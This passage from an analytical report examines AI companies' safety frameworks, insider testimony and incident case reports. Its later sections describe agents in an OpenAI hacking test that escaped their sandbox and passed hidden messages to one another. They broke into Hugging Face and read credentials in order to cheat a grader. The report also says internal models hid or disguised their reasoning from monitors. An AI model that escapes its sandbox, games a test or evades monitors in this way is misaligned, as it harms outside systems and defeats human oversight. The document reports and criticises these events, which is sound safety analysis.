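So the promises lapse in a close race with one reckless competitor, which is when the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Two other parts of the policy soften this. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even when it hasn't promised one. The policy is also strictest about approval when Anthropic defends its own risk by pointing to the risk that others already pose. In that case, the chief executive and the officer can't approve the report by themselves, and the board and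 the Trust have to agree.

OpenAI has had a clause of this type since April 2025. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

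Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100. OpenAI requires 80 for a certain ability, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a score of 20. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 30, if it judged that this added little risk. The clause has some logic, because if anyone can get the same dangerous answer from the rival's model, OpenAI's strict filter mostly stops honest biologists from doing their work.

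But a weaker filter at OpenAI could add to the risk from the rival's model. OpenAI's service may be easier to use, better known or available in more countries, so it could help people who would never have tried the rival's. Staying "more protective" than a very careless company is also a low standard. The public announcement is the most useful of the conditions, because outsiders could at least see that OpenAI had used the clause and challenge its estimate.

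One prediction from the race models was that companies would write exceptions for competition into their frameworks, and both have done so. This shows that the people who wrote the rules expected to come under pressure to relax safeguards because of a rival, but not that either company has relaxed one for that reason.

### A halt that ends when the company writes a standard

On paper, OpenAI's rule for Critical models is now firmer than anything in Anthropic's policy. It covers development as well as release, and it applies regardless of what rivals do, unless OpenAI invokes its clause about them. Its weakness is that development may resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

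In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity and that the framework would change. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at Critical, described the safeguards it had built and judged them sufficient under the existing framework. It released the model two days later.

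The company decided what "good enough" safeguards meant for its first Critical model while it was preparing to launch that model, when it had the most to lose from a strict standard. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but a standard written a year earlier, though less well informed, would have been harder to fit to the result.

OpenAI has since been working on rules for an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to formalize the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections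 for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

This is a sensible direction, because the decision to release comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. The Hugging Face break-in happened before anyone had to decide whether to release the model involved, so even a perfect release procedure would not have prevented it.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

In its count of common elements, METR checks whether a company's policy includes a given topic, such as conditions for halting or oversight of the policy. Two other groups have tried to grade the quality of the companies' work.

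*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices their competitors have already written down.

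They found that companies generally don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. METR found that most frameworks contain conditions for halting, and both findings can be true if many of those conditions are vague. For example, "We will stop if we lack adequate safeguards" is a condition, but nobody can tell in advance when it will apply.

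The other set of grades comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, for which the institute also ran its survey of safety teams. Seven reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators, and no company scored above a C+ overall. The index also covers safety work beyond a company's framework, so a good framework alone can't earn a high grade.

Low marks from two different methods are some evidence that the companies' rules and practices fall short of what risk specialists want, but weaker evidence of danger. A score depends on which criteria the graders include and how strict they are, and a score of 35% doesn't mean a framework is half as safe as one that scores 70%. The December scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy two months later.

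### Why following the rules is hard to check

Even a framework with full marks would show only what a company intended to do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

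Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, and a three-day delay is minor. The missing techniques are more serious, because leaving them out can make a model look less capable than it is. Nobody could have discovered any of these lapses by reading the policy. Anthropic then relaxed the three-month deadline it had missed and dropped the required margin, explaining that nobody yet knew how to measure it with confidence. Both changes may have been right, but they meant that the same conduct a year later would have followed the rules.

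Much of the important wording also requires judgement. By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and needed "more subjective" assessments than it would like. In July it revised that threshold again. When the assessment is subjective, an honest official and a dishonest one could both write "below the threshold", and the published rule would not help a reader tell them apart.

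Outside checks can narrow the gap. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Because the reviewer checks only whether the company took the required steps, the review could catch a missing report or a late test, but not a wrong conclusion in a risk report that everybody signed on time.

Employees are better placed to notice violations, because they can compare the rules with what happens inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff report violations. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect people from retaliation and gives its board quarterly figures. It also promises that any non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, will leave people free to raise safety concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate reports and act on those it can substantiate. Neither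 company promises to hold back a release while it investigates a report.

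## Testimony: what safety staff report from inside

Employees can compare a company's rules with what people there do, and since 2024 many have publicly described what they saw. Court testimony is usually the strongest evidence, because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and have to answer questions from the other side. Open letters are usually weaker, because the signers risk their reputations but decide what to leave out. Anonymous accounts are usually the weakest, because the sources risk less if they are wrong and readers can't tell how much they could see. There are exceptions, since a sworn witness may know little about the question that matters, and companies sometimes confirm what an anonymous source said.

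### Four teams at OpenAI

Much of the criticism from former OpenAI staff concerns teams that the company has dissolved or rearranged.

| Team | Its task | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI moved the work into other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world could manage very capable AI | Until October 2024 | Its leader resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
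| Mission Alignment | Explain the company's mission to staff and the public | September 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI gave its six or seven members other work and made its leader chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assess and limit catastrophic risks | From October 2023 | OpenAI gave its subjects to separate leads. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the team still exists |

OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Lawfare calls this "not a trivial commitment" because computing is OpenAI's main expense. But the amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added capacity. If capacity doubled every year, the share would fall from 20% to 5% in two years.

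Staff said the team did not get even that much computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, about half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

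Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his statement, which is a reason to give less weight to his general view of OpenAI's culture. It is a weaker reason to doubt his complaint about computing power, because OpenAI could have answered that by publishing how much his team received.

By August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo could name eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, according to Fortune. The list doesn't show why they left, however. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on the list, also went to Anthropic, but he wrote that he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. Leike, who worked on related problems at OpenAI in the same year, had the opposite impression.

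The end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team involved less conflict. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes its leader, Miles Brundage, as working on policies to help both the company and society. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes his reason for leaving: "I think I can be more effective externally."

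Mission Alignment did little or no testing of models, so closing it probably had no direct effect on releases. OpenAI called the change routine.

The Preparedness team matters more because it ran the tests for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, OpenAI described this as streamlining before its stock market listing. The article first ran without a comment from OpenAI, which then denied disbanding the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

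Both sides accept that OpenAI now divides the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI seems to have dissolved the team as a group with one manager and one list of priorities, but the team still exists if the word only means that somebody does the work.

OpenAI's four reorganisations in just over two years don't by themselves show that it treated safety teams worse than others. The company grew from roughly 770 employees in late 2023 to about 4,000 in early 2026, and companies growing that fast reorganise often. A critic would need to know how many product teams it broke up over the same period. OpenAI's unmet promise of computing power is better evidence, because a particular team needed it and, by its leader's account, struggled to get it.

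### Under oath

A jury heard some of these complaints in the trial over OpenAI's future. Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI for almost three and a half years. She said the company had shifted from research towards products while its safety teams eroded. She is unlikely to have shaped her story to suit Musk, because she had complained long before she became a witness. When she resigned in late 2024, she told colleagues in a message quoted by Futurism that she was "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". She gave Brundage's departure and the end of AGI Readiness as reasons.

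OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 to users in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, 2026). She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low, so that people would follow the process reliably later.

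This account is unusually well supported. The New York Times had published it in June 2024, based on what Kokotajlo had heard at OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The episode dates from late 2022, before OpenAI had a safety framework, so it doesn't show whether anyone could skip a review today. It does show that even when a review board exists, a partner that holds the model may be able to test it without waiting for the board. Harmless exceptions like this one became routine at NASA.

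Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. This weakens Musk's image as a champion of safety more than it helps OpenAI, because Campbell had worked at only one of the two companies and xAI is not a demanding comparison.

Former directors gave evidence about what OpenAI's board knew. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. One director who had voted to fire him was heard on the same day as Campbell and an expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reports that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Witnesses that week also described products that OpenAI had launched without a proper safety review or without telling the board.

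Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, former technology chief Mira Murati and former director Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Toner had said in a 2024 podcast that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI responded at the time that a law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed Altman's firing and concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

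Toner's claim and the law firm's conclusion can both be right. Directors may dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust him, even if they don't believe any product is dangerous. But the lack of trust is itself a safety problem at OpenAI, because only the board can reverse a release decision, and directors who hear about a launch from social media are too late to do so.

The trial was a poor setting for finding out how often teams had skipped a review or whether they still did. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Each side also chose its own witnesses, and Campbell was called by a competitor of OpenAI.

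### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few people outside top management would have had a better view of what was ready on launch day.

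Robinson objects to OpenAI's method more than to any single decision. OpenAI releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards in response, which it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". The method relies on failures to show the company what to fix. Robinson adds that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, so a method that worked for a chatbot could end in disaster with a model that can run cyberattacks.

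A former OpenAI safety staffer wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after publishing it, which fits that description.

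OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are useful, but most are improvements made after a failure, which is the pattern Robinson criticised. In OpenAI's favour, Constantin notes that the company shelved a launch that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

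The argument has some gaps. Slower launches alone would not have prevented Robinson's main example, the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also learn things from small early failures that no laboratory test would reveal, just as the nuclear industry learned a good deal from its accidents. A company that waited for certainty might release a much stronger model with no experience of how people misuse weaker ones.

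The comparison with nuclear plants also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts, all three will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if the same trick defeats them all. Engineers can put a backup pump in a different building, on a different power supply. AI companies often use one model to monitor another, and a model that can detect when it is being observed may get past several monitors in the same way. Robinson is right that other industries know how to layer safeguards, but they haven't had to do so with a component that can detect when it is being inspected.

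### Three dismissals

Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not publish details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

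The three published their side in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied having leaked anything to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra's reasoning might be harder to monitor. Their individual cases differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
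- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- Wang says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

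OpenAI should be able to check much of this, because IT requests and messages to managers leave records. Outsiders can't, so they have only a detailed account from people involved and a general one from the company, and both sides have an obvious interest. Both accounts could be sincere, since a written rule may have forbidden something the team allowed in practice. The letter hints at this when it says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation and that Korbak followed them "as they then stood".

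Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, the way it handled them may have discouraged other staff from speaking. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so, and that if normal conduct can become grounds for sudden dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. Such fear is hard to measure because its main effect is that people say less. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss individuals, but it could do what the letter asks and explain, without naming anyone, which kinds of contact with outside testers it permits.

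The letter also contains some of the warmest praise for OpenAI in this testimony, and the praise is more credible than a press release because the company had just fired the people who wrote it. They say that until that week they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They count OpenAI's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements.

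### Anthropic: one resignation and one reply

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, worked on pretraining and was not on the safety staff. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. In his view, their researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

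Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it might in the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

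So his resignation is evidence that somebody who helped to train Anthropic's models believed in the mechanism the race models describe, and thought it strong enough to warrant giving up a lot of money. It doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a test. He also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pushing ahead.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered him the next day. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He defended Anthropic as "trying its best" but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal judgement that nobody can check. The admission about the plan is stronger evidence, because he leads that work and Anthropic gains nothing obvious from the admission.

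Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a careful person does more good inside or outside a company that is racing its competitors. Anthropic faced the same question when it gave up its promise to pause.

An earlier resignation from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew (2026) groups him with at least three other people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, a serious complaint but one unrelated to whether models were dangerous. Anyone who counts "safety resignations" should check what each person objected to.

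### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a wider dispute at both companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the dispute said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

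The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models find more ways to cheat during reinforcement learning. The second concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers have relied on reading it to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy monitors.

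Two dozen is a lot of sources, but not all of them worked at the two companies, and readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves. "Many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand. The general worry about monitoring has better support because named people have expressed it, whereas no named person has confirmed that unreleased models write cover stories. Korbak's work at OpenAI included finding out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The letter he signed also quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the ability to read a model's reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

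Neither company denied the report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. If a company withheld a model because staff thought it unsafe, it would still use the model for its own research, with the risks that internal deployment brings, so the decision would not be as clear a success for self-governance as it appears. Customers, academics and most outside testers would also never see the model, so the public would depend even more on what employees were willing to say.

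### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Almost all of this testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills mentions that researchers have also resigned from Google over safety, usually after years there. The best-known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

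In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, signed it. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, but wanted staff to have the right to speak out before anyone needed it. His statement is favourable to Google, but it is old by the standards of this industry.

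The most relevant named account from Meta concerns ordinary products. Zvika Krieger, its former director of responsible innovation, told NPR in 2025 that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He was commenting on Meta's plan to let product teams start their own risk reviews by questionnaire. His point would also apply to frontier models if Meta reviewed them the same way, but he did not say that it does.

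The highest-ranking witness at xAI is Elon Musk. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted under oath to not knowing what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them. He may have known the documents by another name, but the head of a frontier developer should recognise a description of the main report on whether its models are safe. In February 2026, a former xAI employee told The Verge anonymously that safety was "a dead org" there. This fits reports that the safety team had two or three people, but the source had already left the company.

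Staff at Google and Meta may be silent because they are content, because they are more cautious, or because fewer reporters call them. Their silence is not a reason to rank either company above OpenAI, whose employees may talk more partly because they were used to disagreeing openly.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of safety staff, and the number of public critics doesn't show how many staff are unhappy. Suppose that ten of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety employees criticised the company in public. If a quarter of unhappy employees speak out, 40 are unhappy and most of the staff are satisfied. If one in sixteen does, 160 are unhappy, which is most of the staff.

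Selection bias affects this testimony in both directions. Satisfied employees have little reason to write an essay, and newspapers have little reason to print one. But unhappy employees have reasons to keep quiet, including their salaries, shares and colleagues, and the wish to fix things from inside.

Money used to be an especially strong reason to stay silent at OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. Because this left some people free to talk, the growth of public criticism since then doesn't prove that conditions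 became worse.

Letters and petitions signed by many employees give a better idea of what staff think than individual resignations do. After the board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They knew him far better than outsiders did, but many also stood to profit from a planned share sale that his departure put at risk. By October 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the speed of AI development. That is around a tenth of the February workforce and nearly twice the number of safety staff that Kolter reported in May. Unless the safety teams had grown enormously since then, many of the signatures came from people who build or sell the models.

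Companies have tried to give staff a safer way to object than resigning. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading developer had published such a policy in full. Anthropic's procedure for reporting violations of its scaling policy offers similar protections. California law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

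These channels work best for someone who has seen a colleague break a rule, but much of the testimony since 2024 is about other problems. Leike said that his team lacked computing power, Robinson thought the whole method was wrong, and Coxon objected to a race in which he had seen no corners cut. None of them needed a hotline to report a violation, and an employee who thinks the rules are too weak still has to persuade the people who wrote them. Korbak and Balesni's dispute with OpenAI was about contact with outside organisations. A policy that protects a report to a manager, a director or a regulator may not cover a technical conversation with METR.

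## Case reports: releases stopped, releases delayed and a failure during testing

The break-in that Korbak and Balesni investigated influenced most of OpenAI's decisions about its models in the second half of 2026. OpenAI has published a detailed account of it, and documents on the models it delayed, cancelled and released afterwards. Anthropic has explained some of its own delays. The companies chose what to put in these accounts, but the accounts include dates, numbers and admissions that most testimony lacks.

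### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model is given flawed software and has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

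OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to cheat as a main cause of the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the hidden answer but kept hacking for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking didn't improve their scores.

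Training may have encouraged this. In one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and some earned rewards for it. Anthropic's login-screen tasks had the same flaw. A few agents recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to join in.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
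|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted their messages | Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
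| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | OpenAI connected this with its own tests on 20 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

The early alarms worked, but staff did not treat them as signs that the models had escaped control. In early July, they handled an overloaded service and some leaked credentials as operational problems, much as NASA's managers had treated falling foam as a maintenance problem. The agents set up a new message board the day the rebuilt service came back.

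The burden of proof was also misplaced, as it had been at NASA. The test continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the people on duty to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### The monitors that were not running

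OpenAI had better checks than these but did not use them during the tests. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

That is a good reason to turn off a filter that makes a model refuse, since a refusal would hide what the model can do, but not to omit a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, since such a monitor needn't change the score. OpenAI already ran these monitors on many of its large training runs and on most internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest uses, but not on the hacking tests.

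OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software used with a model in ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in this test. These results suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped a lot. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after learning what the agents had done, so its estimate about the alert is probably too favourable, and the monitors may be less good at spotting future incidents.

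### Why rules about release missed the danger

Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have had a release decision or a system card. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family already on sale, but customers got it with filters that were switched off for the test. A review of the product could not show how the model would behave without those filters.

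A model that had no customers attacked Hugging Face. Rules about release are not designed for this kind of harm, because they are based on the assumption that harm reaches the public through customers. A hacking test can be riskier than ordinary use because the company runs its strongest models with its weakest safeguards and instructs them to attack something.

Capability thresholds have a related weakness. A company learns which safeguards a model needs only after testing it, so a dangerous model will already have run without them. The only way to avoid this is to assume the model is dangerous until the results are known. OpenAI now does something close to this by requiring reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

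Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on its public models. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, who said at a briefing that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also thought the tests companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which they have used the model. If so, readers can learn little about the risk inside the company from a system card, even if it describes the product accurately.

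These failures can also stay hidden for months. An OpenAI agent got into four Australian government websites in June, but the government learned of it only in September, through a general email address (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). OpenAI apologised for how it had communicated. Altman said the company was working through petabytes of agents' activity records, which is far more than people can read. Chan said the AI tools investigators used to review the records were "super, super unreliable".

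Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the break-in as an example, but the bill might not cover it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report serious events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The sponsors had drafted the text before anybody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were, which may explain the gap.

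Stricter rules for testing can also delay safety work. When OpenAI paused work after the break-in, safety and alignment research had to wait to move to more secure systems, although the company moved it first. If every dangerous test needs weeks of preparation, staff may run fewer of them and learn about a model's abilities later. That is a reason to build secure test systems before they are needed, so that staff can run enough tests safely.

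### Astra in August: a pause and a finding

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI confirmed this on 18 August and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, then restarted the large run on 28 August.

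Meanwhile, staff were testing Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

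OpenAI's staff made this finding, and the company published it while it was still uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI stopped only some of the work on Astra. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing met the new security rules, but a significant number of jobs were still paused. This may be a fair reading of the framework, since OpenAI had at least specified the rules that work had to meet.

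OpenAI also does not seem to have seriously considered cancelling Astra. Three days after the finding, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model, though the timing and safeguards were still open questions.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

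The best evidence for the release came from a test that OpenAI built after the break-in. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which was a big improvement in the behaviour that had caused the break-in.

The test result may overstate how far the underlying problem had shrunk. OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, and a model can behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. The company was relying on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and that reasoning was becoming less informative.

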